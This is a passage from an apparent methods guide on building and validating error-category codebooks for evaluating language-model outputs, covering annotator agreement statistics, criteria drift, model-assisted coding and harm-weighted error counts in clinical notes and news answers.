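The prompt probably affected the results too. It asked for empathetic language, so some of the emotionalising may come from the model following that instruction. It is less likely to explain the speculation, which it prohibited but which still appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. The psychiatrists found no omissions, which they attribute partly to the prompt's emphasis on preserving content. But a type of error can seem absent from a study because the reviewers classified it as something else. The suicidality error, for example, could count as an omission, since the rewrite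 leaves out intentions and behaviour.

The three psychiatrists often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64, below the usual minimum of 0.67. All three read 20 of the notes, but each read only some of the rest. Other readers might well have counted more or fewer than 55 speculations, though the next most common kinds of error had only 15 each. No patients took part, although the rewritten notes were meant for them, and they might have objected to things the psychiatrists accepted.

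GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old when the study appeared in April 2026, so the study's counts can't be used to estimate how often current models make these errors. Its method and its list of things to look for are more useful.

### Writing the codebook

Reviewers need written definitions to apply the categories consistently. A codebook contains these definitions, along with examples and rules for difficult cases. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues gave each category a definition and a sentence distinguishing it from similar categories. An attribution error, for instance, assigns an action or quality to the wrong person, and reviewers should ignore problems of grammar or psychiatric meaning when deciding whether the category applies.

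A category needs at least a definition, an example, a near miss, and a rule for overlaps. An entry for the suicidality error might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Narrowed risk assessment |
| Definition | The rewrite gives a clinician's assessment of risk in words that cover less than the original did |
| Example | "No suicidality" becomes "does not express any suicidal thoughts" |
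| Near miss | "No suicidality" becomes "no suicidal thoughts, intentions or behaviour". This is plainer and keeps the meaning, so it is not an error |
| Overlap | If the rewrite also adds a reason that the original lacks, record that as a separate error of speculation |

The near miss often shows where a category ends better than the example does, but it is easy to leave out. Without it, a cautious reviewer might flag every paraphrase of a risk assessment, including the good ones. The best near misses usually come from cases that reviewers have argued about.

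Many errors fit two definitions, so there needs to be a rule for choosing between them. For example, reading "n3" as "three times a day" misinterprets an abbreviation, but it also changes the clinical meaning of the note. The psychiatrists defined their categories so that this counts as an abbreviation error. They were less successful at separating structural errors from content distortion when the model had expanded bullet points into full sentences, and they acknowledge that the two categories overlap there.

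When an error fits more than one category, one solution is to give it a single label, chosen by a set order of priority, so that the counts add up to the number of errors. Another is to allow several labels, so that a hospital can count every error involving a dose, whatever caused it. Adding up the labels will then overstate the number of errors. Either rule can work as long as the codebook states which one applies.

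Reviewers also have to decide how broad a category should be. "Speculation" could cover both a harmless remark about a doctor's vacation and an invented reason for stopping a drug. A category is usually worth splitting if its errors need different repairs or differ greatly in potential harm. Reviewers should probably merge two categories if they can't tell them apart even with good near-miss examples. An "other" category is useful for errors that fit nowhere else, provided someone rereads it occasionally to check whether some of them belong in a new category.

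### Starting from professional standards

Journalists have long had written standards for accuracy, attribution and balance, so they can name categories of error before reading any outputs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Their five criteria were accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the cited source lacks), and context.

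Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters worked in 14 languages and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead a reader.

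The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The assistants differed a good deal in which criteria they failed. The accuracy column excludes direct quotes, which the journalists graded in a separate question.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Accuracy | Sourcing | Context |
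|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its main problem was sourcing, which includes naming a broadcaster without linking to anything. Excluding Gemini lowers the combined figure for sourcing problems from 31% to 18%. ChatGPT and Copilot had almost identical overall results, but Copilot had significant problems with context more than twice as often. All four products have changed since 2025, so the table is better evidence for using separate error categories than for choosing an assistant.

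The broadcasters' own teams checked every issue a journalist had marked as significant. This would catch false alarms but not errors the journalist had overlooked, so the true rates could be higher.

The organisers also asked the journalists to describe the problems they found. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) uses these descriptions to divide the broad criteria into 38 failure modes, each with a definition and at least one example. Fourteen of them concern sourcing, including dead links, a news story from 2006 cited as current, and a satirical website cited as fact. A developer would need a different fix for each of these.

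Some of the failure modes are similar, such as fabricated and altered quotes. A fabricated quote is one that nobody said, such as a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that was missing from the source Gemini cited. An altered quote changes the wording of a real one, as when ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling the tariffs a "stupid trade war", when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." The toolkit also allows several labels for one answer. For example, ChatGPT invented both a source and a policy when it linked to a non-existent Wikipedia article on the EU's "Enlargement Goals for 2040".

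Professional standards can miss errors that no human professional would make. Perplexity answered a question in Ukrainian with a reply in Bulgarian, and Gemini told a user that astronauts stuck in space were a "misconception", although two had just spent nine months there. The toolkit puts such problems in an extra section called "operational issues". The journalists' grading form had no question about them, so the study can't give their rates, except for refusals to answer. The toolkit puts other odd errors in categories that hardly fit. For example, ChatGPT answered a question about voting in East Germany with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv, and the toolkit lists this under "providing context".

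Starting from outputs has the opposite weakness, because reviewers can only name errors that occur in their sample. For example, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, which the Norwegian press code generally advises against. Reviewers saw this error because the Norwegian broadcaster had added its own question about the case to the 30 shared questions, none of which would have revealed it. They could have taken the rule from the press code beforehand.

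Standards also help with omissions. A journalist who must grade an answer for context has to ask what a reader would need to know.

The two approaches work well together if the reading comes first. Once reviewers have categories from the outputs, they can go through the professional standards and ask how a model might break each rule. They should label any category that comes only from the standards as not yet seen, and then search for examples. (Lawyers can also draw on court filings in which someone has already caught the errors.)

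### Criteria drift

Reviewers often change their standards while they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and picks automatic checks that match the grades. The outputs in the study came from a model that had extracted the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

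Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to relax the rule to require only most entities to be proper nouns.

Hashtags caused similar trouble. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags in the output, but they meant different things by it. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to extract nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Including a near miss in the rule would have exposed the difference at once, but the participants didn't know the rule needed one until they saw the outputs. As one of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

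This was a small study of a simple task, and some of the drift may have come from the tool, which made participants give a single good or bad grade on all the criteria at once. Three of them found this difficult. The finding is still plausible for medicine and law, where the criteria are harder to state. The psychiatrists in Brandenburg also re-evaluated their categories repeatedly before settling on them.

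Some drift is learning, as when the participant who worked out what to do about "#Nike" ended up with a better rule. The change to the proper-noun rule is more worrying because it moved the standard towards what the model was already doing. A psychiatrist who has read 50 notes with a speculative sentence in each might likewise stop seeing the speculation as an error. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down a reason for every change to the codebook. They can reasonably relax a rule because the wording would not mislead a patient, but not because the model uses that wording all the time.

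Drift also makes the counts unreliable unless reviewers relabel earlier outputs. Suppose 40% of outputs fail a strict rule and 10% fail a looser one, and a reviewer switches from the strict rule to the looser one halfway through a batch. The second half will seem far better than the first, although the model hasn't changed. One participant in the EvalGen study tried to avoid this by continuing to give bad grades, to match earlier ones, to outputs that no longer seemed bad. That keeps the labels consistent with a rule the reviewer no longer agrees with. It's better to change the rule, relabel the earlier outputs, and finalize the codebook before measuring anything.

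Even a fixed codebook will eventually need revising. Shankar and colleagues point out that people's criteria depend partly on the outputs they have seen, so a new model or prompt can make the criteria drift again.

### How much a language model can do

A language model can take over much of the sorting. People disagree about whether it should also do the first reading.

Husain and Shankar want a person to read the first 30 traces alone. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool for working this way. As the person annotates, an agent updates the list of categories, checks earlier records for each new pattern, and chooses what the person should read next. The agent's checks also help with criteria drift, because a reviewer might skip the tedious work of going back through earlier records. Husain doesn't report a test of the tool against other methods.

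Some evidence supports letting a model suggest categories earlier. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. But one of the two who graded outputs first found rules that weren't in the prompt, and a model has only the prompt to work from if nobody has read the outputs. Another participant, who hadn't graded first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

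In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models often do worse on a question when they receive it as an image instead of text. GPT-5.2 read 1,000 wrong answers and proposed 415 open codes. It then compared further errors with these codes until 50 in a row needed no new one. People reviewed every change the model proposed, and a human expert did the final axial coding.

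Under the resulting categories, calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text, while the share of conceptual errors hardly changed. These shares and the much shorter answers to images suggested that the models still had the knowledge but were skipping their working. When Sun and colleagues trained one model on its own worked solutions, its accuracy on image versions of school mathematics problems rose from 31% to 93%.

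But GPT-5.2 had an easier job than the psychiatrists. Every answer it received was already known to be wrong and came with the correct answer, so it only had to describe the errors. The psychiatrists also had to find the errors in the rewritten notes, which is much of the work.

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) gave models a larger role. The team studied agents that search the web and write long reports. Five models from different companies did the open coding, starting from a list of failures in earlier research. The team then merged similar codes and discarded rare ones, leaving 51 codes. Three experts labelled samples of 24 to 54 records over three rounds, and spent about five hours after each round settling disagreements and refining the definitions. They finished with 14 categories.

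To check that the list was complete, the OPPO team coded 36 records from two agents that they hadn't used to build it, and found no new categories. By the arithmetic for random samples given earlier, an unseen kind of error could still occur in up to about 8% of such records. Sun and colleagues also dropped codes that occurred only once, but kept any that were conceptually critical. Discarding rare codes would be riskier in medicine, so a hospital would need a similar exception for errors that could seriously harm someone.

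Cemri and colleagues automated the most of this work. Their system, AdaMAST, writes the whole list of failure codes from an agent's traces, with no human annotation. Four models then label five new traces at a time and discuss their differences. The system accepts the list once the models' agreement reaches 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance agreement, and the codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

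This kind of agreement shows that the models can apply the categories consistently, but as Cemri and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the categories are correct. Suppose four models read 100 rewritten psychiatric notes. Thirty contain an obvious invention, and ten others contain only the suicidality error. If all four models flag the same 30 notes and pass the other 70, they agree perfectly but miss all ten of the errors that a psychiatrist would worry about most.

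Language models could easily agree with each other and all be wrong, because they learn from much of the same text and may miss the same things. Their agreement is even less informative if they discuss their answers first, since a model can change its answer to match the others. Revising the categories until the models agree may also favour distinctions that models can make easily over those that require an expert.

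So someone has to compare the models' labels with experts'. Cemri and colleagues did this with 117 agent traces that four software engineers had already labelled, using a list of 20 handwritten categories. A panel of models matched the engineers' labels better with AdaMAST's categories than with the handwritten ones (kappa of 0.68 versus 0.52). When the panel was four copies of one model instead of a mix, kappa for AdaMAST's categories fell to 0.63, which is consistent with similar models making the same mistakes.

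This is good evidence that a model can write categories experts would recognise, at least for software agents. But the comparison covers only broad areas of failure, and experts might still disagree with the models about the specific codes. Failures also tend to be easier to see in agent traces, for example when an agent repeats a failed command without changing it, than in a narrowed risk assessment, which reads like ordinary prose.

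AdaMAST also gives some support for making separate categories in each domain. Cemri and colleagues used it to make lists of codes for six kinds of task, including competitive programming and mathematics. On average, two lists shared only 14% of their combined codes, though they shared 50% when the codes were grouped into broad families. Some of the difference may be in wording, since two runs on the same task might also produce different names.

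Comparing a model's open codes with an expert's is harder than comparing labels, because there is no single correct set of codes. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024) merges the codes from several people and models into one list, then measures how much of the list each coder covered and how much each contributed that nobody else did. The paper tests this on 127 messages from an online teaching community, with four human coders and four versions of a model. A model told to write far too many codes scored higher on both measures, so a high score can simply reflect a long list. A model that had read the wrong conversation covered only 36% of the merged list, and its codes differed sharply from everyone else's.

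A hospital could do a simpler version by hand. A clinician would write open codes for a random batch of notes without seeing the model's categories, and someone would then compare the two lists. The errors that only the clinician noticed are the ones to examine first, because adding more models might never have revealed them.

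## Testing whether annotators apply the categories alike

Two people can read the same codebook and still label the same note differently. If one clinician counts twelve errors in a batch of notes and another counts six, the measured error rate depends on who labeled the notes. To check for this, a team has two or more annotators label the same outputs independently and then compares the labels.

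### Kappa and alpha

The simplest comparison is the share of items on which the labels match, but some labels will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The chance term in kappa comes from how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

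Kappa is for two annotators who each give every item one label. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with three or more annotators and when annotators skip some items. If the labels are ordered, it can count "mild" against "severe" as a bigger disagreement than "mild" against "moderate". Alpha suited the psychiatric notes study because there were three annotators and not all of them read every note. Alpha in that study was 0.64.

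Researchers often describe these numbers in words, but not always the same words. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industrial workflows, calls a kappa of 0.456 moderate. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, calls anything from 0.4 to 0.6 substantial. Reporting the number is more useful than reporting only the label, and including the counts used to calculate it is even more useful.

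### Agreement on rare errors

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences. Each flags five as errors, and they have two flags in common.

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A doesn't flag | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Two annotators who each flag five of 100 sentences can agree on 94 of them mostly by chance. If they flagged sentences at random, they would both flag a given sentence 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa, which corrects for it, is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each had flagged 50 sentences instead, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

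A more direct measure uses only the flags. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, which gives 4/10, or 0.40. So if one annotator flags a sentence, there is a 40% chance that the other does too.

With so few errors, kappa is also unstable. One more shared flag would raise it to 0.58, and one fewer would lower it to 0.16. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their kappa on one scale was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 (almost no agreement) to 0.64 (fairly good agreement).

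Kappa can be low even when raters agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. In one such case, in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on an item, but kappa (in a version for several raters) was 0.027. For items on which everyone always gave the same answer, kappa was undefined because the formula gave zero divided by zero. Alpha has the same problem. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), alpha was negative for four models that never got past the first stage of a rating scale, although these were among the models the raters agreed about most.

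A larger sample helps, as does adding outputs that are likely to contain errors. Yan recommends at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more samples for testing a judge model, and a test of human annotators also needs plenty of failures. But kappa from a sample enriched this way doesn't apply to ordinary notes, because kappa depends on how common the errors are.

In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians separately checked model-written summaries of 46 medical documents, sentence by sentence. Their agreement on the supported sentences was 0.98 or 0.99 for every type of document, but their agreement on the hallucinated sentences was much lower.

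| Summaries of | Sentences | Clinician 1 flagged | Clinician 2 flagged | Both flagged | Agreement on flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 465 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Hospital stays | 228 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Chest X-rays | 79 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

For the hospital stays, the hallucination rate is 5.3% according to one clinician and 2.6% according to the other. In 6 of the 16 cases, they disagreed about whether the summary contained any hallucination. The X-ray figures look better but are based on three sentences.

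The same clinicians agreed much more about what the hospital summaries had left out (0.85). This is surprising, since identifying an omission requires judging what matters. The clinicians answered two separate questions about each source sentence, whether it was important and whether the summary covered it, which may have helped. Omissions were also far more common in these summaries, so the figure is more reliable.

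Averaging agreement over all categories can hide differences between them, so a team that reports only the average may not know which definitions to rewrite. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair software, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on errors in the repairs but only 0.49 on errors in the models' understanding of the bugs.

### Before and after a shared codebook

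In *TeXFix-Bench*, Venkateshmurthy (2026) and a second annotator had no shared codebook and described 168 faults in their own words. People had made these faults in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents, and each one stopped a document from compiling. A set of synonym rules then sorted the descriptions into 18 categories. The two annotators' categories matched for 41% of the faults, against 11% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.34.

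The annotators' labels failed to match mainly because they differed in level of detail. One annotator used 22 labels and the other used 120, many of which described a single case, and no synonym rule could reliably match the two sets. The annotators also differed over whether to name the symptom or the cause. For example, if a writer uses a command without loading its package, the compiler reports an unknown command, and both "unknown command" and "missing package" correctly describe the fault.

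The kappa of 0.34 between the two annotators is weak evidence against the 18 categories, because neither annotator had them while labelling. Venkateshmurthy also wrote a program that applies the categories, and its labels matched the first annotator's with a kappa of 0.64. This shows that a program can apply the rules, but the rules for settling disputes are built into it, so a second person might still disagree. A better test would be to give both annotators the finished codebook and have them label outputs that nobody used to write it.

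In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 1,593 failures of AI agents into 65 types. The failures were reported in research papers and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. In a pilot, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and annotators interpreted the finer types differently. Li and colleagues then refined the codebook, the rules for borderline cases and the templates for extracting evidence from each report, and froze all of them before the main round.

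In that round, a software engineer labelled the failures and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reviewed them. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.72 on the research papers and 0.81 on GitHub, so a model with the written rules usually chose the same type as the engineer. The figures don't measure whether a second engineer would agree with the first, and Li and colleagues treat them only as supporting evidence.

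A second person labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from the papers without seeing any earlier labels. Agreement between the two people was 0.72 on the papers, the same as between the engineer and the model, but only 0.65 on GitHub, which was still far better than in the pilot. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the new rules, because the codebook and the templates changed at the same time.

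### Remedies and their costs

**Boundary rules** specify how annotators should label borderline cases. Li and colleagues label a failure by the earliest stage at which the evidence shows it arose. If an agent misunderstands its goal and so writes a wrong answer, they label the failure as a misunderstanding. A clinic could use the same rule for a scribe that transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty" and copies the wrong dose into the note. This would count as a transcription error, even though the doctor first notices the wrong dose. *AraHalluEval* (2025), which tests Arabic models, counts a grammatical error as a hallucination only if it causes a misunderstanding. After a pilot, its organisers added more counterexamples for cases like this.

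A clearer codebook can make annotators agree much more. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies. One task was deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Sharper definitions, with guidance for mixed cases, raised alpha among the three annotators from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the increase may be due to familiarity, since they were labelling the same texts a second time.

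Rules take time to write and learn, and long instructions can make results worse. Two of the smaller language models in the study did worse with the revised codebook. A rule can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. For example, if annotators must mark every doubtful sentence as correct, they will agree more often, but the count will miss real errors.

Merging two categories removes any disagreement about which of them applies, but it also loses the distinction between them. In *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, three annotators rated health websites on a five-point scale and couldn't consistently tell "probably" reliable from "possibly" reliable. Merging the five classes into three raised kappa in all nine comparisons between annotators, in one case from 0.11 to 0.43. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic questions and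 answers, kappa between experts and reviewers was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on its broad type and 0.80 on its fine type. Merging the fine types would lose a lot of detail for a small gain in agreement, so it wouldn't be worthwhile there.

If annotators can give an error several labels, they don't have to guess which one the other annotator will choose when two definitions fit. But ordinary kappa assumes one label per item, so the team has to calculate a separate yes-or-no kappa for each category. Annotators may also differ in how freely they add a second label.

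**Adjudication** means settling each disagreement by discussion or by asking a senior expert. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, the two annotators met face to face with two more experienced colleagues, and a label became final only once the annotators agreed. That takes four people's time for every disputed case. Because the final labels show no disagreement, they also can't be used to judge whether another pair of annotators could reproduce them. Teams should calculate kappa from the labels assigned before adjudication and keep those labels. If the same dispute keeps coming back, writing a boundary rule takes less time than meeting again.

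### A bad category or a contested question

None of these remedies will help if an annotator overlooked the error. Yan reports that people can miss up to half of the defects once they are tired from reading hundreds of samples. The second clinician who reviewed the hospital summaries may have flagged fewer sentences for this reason, or may have had a stricter idea of what counts as a hallucination, and we can't tell which from the totals.

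A simple way to find out why two annotators disagree is to show each one the errors that only the other flagged. If an annotator answers "I missed that," the definition doesn't need to change. If they still disagree, each should explain their label using the codebook's wording. The definition needs revision if they read it differently, but if they read it the same way and still disagree about the case, the question itself may be contested.

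On ordered scales, the size of a disagreement is a further clue to how to fix it. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend adding examples near the boundary when people choose neighbouring levels, and redefining the concept when they are two or more levels apart. Their evidence comes from only four tasks in education and mainly concerns how much language models benefited from better instructions, but the advice takes little effort to try.

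Experts can also disagree on hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates to label texts from two of the studies, in their own areas of research. For each study, they chose the ten texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second. With only two possible labels, tossing coins would produce about 50% agreement. The three doctoral students who ran the study agreed with one another at almost exactly the same rates as the experts.

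This was a small test, and Nakamura and colleagues deliberately chose hard texts, so 60% is not a typical rate. The test does suggest that looking for disagreement among models is a good way to find cases for experts to discuss, but this method can't find errors that every model overlooks.

Some disagreements come from what experts value. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and rubric. Their agreement, on a measure designed for numerical ratings, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches: one put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture.

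Neither a boundary rule nor averaging the ratings can settle which of these approaches is right. If one psychiatrist rates a response 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, which neither of them believes. But these ratings were of quality and safety, and psychiatrists should usually disagree less about factual errors. Those with different approaches can still agree that a note has the wrong dose. They are more likely to disagree about whether leaving out a remark about self-harm was an error.

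Contested cases can have their own labels, as in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which covers answers about European heart guidelines. An automatic checker flagged 606 instances, and an audit classed 284 as true hallucinations, 235 as the checker's mistakes, 50 as conflicts between sources, and 37 as mismatches between versions. Counting the last two groups as hallucinations would have raised the total by 31%, from 284 to 371.

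Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the error rate as a range. If 20 of 200 notes clearly contain an error and annotators have defensible grounds to disagree about another 10, the rate is between 10% and 15%. The range reflects real disagreement, but it becomes useless if annotators call every difficult case contested, so they should have to give a reason each time they do.

### Revising the codebook for a new model

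A new model may make errors that fit none of the categories. Annotators should put these under "other", with a free-text note, until there are enough to compare. Li and colleagues added a type only when several GitHub reports showed the same failure and no existing type covered it. A hospital might reasonably add one after a single error if that error could kill someone.

After each change to the list of categories, Li and colleagues reviewed the failures they had already labelled. They froze the list when these reviews stopped turning up recurring failures that fitted no category. They then tested it on 69 failures from papers published between July 2025 and September 2026, which they kept out of the main counts. All but one fitted an existing category. They call the exception "context collapse" and treat it as a candidate for a new category.

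That is encouraging, but new failures fit the list more easily because it includes general types for failures that annotators can't classify more precisely. One of these types already held 6.4% of the GitHub failures. If a general type grows, the codebook may be out of date.

Relabeling old outputs when a category is added also keeps comparisons between models fair. For example, a clinic might check 200 notes from its old AI scribe and 200 from a new one, and find that the new scribe sometimes presents a finding from an earlier visit as current. The clinic would then add a category for this error and relabel both sets, so that the error is counted for both scribes.

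| Kind of error | Old scribe, first codebook | New scribe, first codebook | Old scribe, revised | New scribe, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Unsupported addition | 20 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Carried over from an earlier visit | – | – | 5 | 12 |
| Other | 8 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 42 | 40 | 42 |

The old scribe made the error five times and the new one made it 12 times, but annotators had originally filed the old scribe's errors under other categories. If the clinic had relabelled only the new notes, the error would have seemed to rise from 0 to 12, and unsupported additions would have seemed to fall from 20 to 15. With the same codebook for both scribes, unsupported additions fell by less, from 20 to 18 under the old codebook or from 18 to 15 under the new one.

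Annotators should relabel more than the "other" errors, because two of the old scribe's five cases had been labelled "unsupported addition". They should also reread some notes they had passed as correct, since people notice more once they know what to look for. If there are too many old notes to reread, a random sample will give an estimate. The clinic should keep the old labels and record which version of the codebook each count uses.

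Annotators' criteria can keep drifting even when the codebook stays the same. To check for this, the clinic can mix some old notes into each new batch without telling annotators which scribe wrote each note. If annotators find twice as many errors in the old notes as they did before, a similar rise in the new notes may be due to drift rather than the new scribe.

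## Ranking the categories by harm

A codebook that annotators apply consistently yields a count for each kind of error, but the most common kind may not be the most dangerous. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* compares two mistakes in a summary of a consultation. Wrongly stating that the patient was vomiting may lead the doctor to give the wrong treatment, while wrongly stating that the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't change the patient's care. Yet both are false statements about vomiting, and most codebooks would count them in the same category.

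Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be preferable if fewer of them do damage. Researchers in other fields already grade errors this way. Reiter cites a study of tourism texts that separates low, medium and high business impact, and a method for evaluating translations that has major, minor and neutral errors. (Researchers have likewise given risk weights to legal claims.)

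The harm also depends on the case. If the patient came in with stomach pain, a false statement that the patient's wife had been vomiting could mislead the doctor by suggesting that they had eaten the same bad food. Annotators therefore need to grade each error in the context of the note it appears in. A fixed grade for a whole category would be quicker but less accurate.

A true statement can also do harm. In one of Reiter's examples, a basketball report gives a player's correct score right after a sentence about the opposing team, so most readers would assume he played for that team. Reiter counts this as a hallucination because the reader ends up believing something false.

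### Two scribes compared

Suppose two AI scribes each write 10,000 sentences. Scribe A makes an error in 1.0% of its sentences, and a tenth of those errors are major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Scribe B makes an error in 0.6% of its sentences, but half of its errors are major.

| | All errors | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| System B | 60 | 30 | 30 |

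B has the better overall rate but makes three times as many major errors. If a note has about 29 sentences, A makes roughly one major error every 35 notes, and B makes one every 12.

Whether A or B is better depends on how much worse a major error is than a minor one. B makes 60 fewer minor errors than A but 20 more major ones, so it does less harm only if a major error is less than three times as bad as a minor one. Few doctors would agree that a wrong drug dose is less than three times as bad as a wrong occupation.

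### Major and minor errors in 450 notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded errors this way in 450 clinical notes written by models. They ran 18 experiments, most of which changed the prompt or the steps a model followed to write a note. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, mostly the same mock visits to a family doctor.

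Fifty doctors annotated the notes and were paid £5 per note. Two doctors checked each note, comparing every sentence with the transcript to find hallucinations and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors sorted the hallucinations into four types.

| Type | Definition | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note contains information that the transcript doesn't | 82 | 43% |
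| Negation | The note denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 29% |
| Contextual | The note mixes topics that are unrelated in the context | 33 | 17% |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that the transcript doesn't explicitly support | 20 | 10% |

They also marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. In the invented note about the woman with a cough, the wrong warfarin dose and the missing penicillin allergy would be major, and the wrong occupation would be minor.

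| | Number | Out of | Rate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 12,999 note sentences | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 49,590 transcript sentences | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

The two rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, or 3.8 per note against 0.4, but the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. This is because the transcripts have almost four times as many sentences as the notes, and many of those sentences are presumably greetings and small talk that no note needs.

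This matters for the main conclusion about harm. Asgari and colleagues argue that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients because a larger share of them are major. That is true of any single error. But the notes had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that wants fewer major errors should probably start with the omissions. (The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because a fact that takes up three sentences of the transcript could count as three omissions.)

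The 1.47% also combines results from different experiments, so it is not the error rate of any particular system. Every experiment with a model used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 18 configurations are different ways of using one old model. Some worked badly, including one in which the model listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. It produced 54 hallucinations, 28% of the total. Another experiment gave the model a deliberately flawed note to correct, and in another the clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

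The two best configurations were much better than the average.

| Errors in 25 notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 8, a structured prompt with style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 11, output in fixed fields | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The notes in experiment 8 had 11 major errors in total, and those in experiment 11 had two. But experiment 8 had only one major hallucination and experiment 11 had two, so someone who counted only major hallucinations would choose the configuration in experiment 8. The difference between one and two hallucinations could easily be chance. Asgari and colleagues also refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to test them, so both configurations might do worse on new consultations.

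Asgari and colleagues compare these results favourably with an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. But different annotators counted the errors in that study. In Asgari and colleagues' own experiment, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Since most of the major errors in their study were omissions, this doesn't clearly favour the model.

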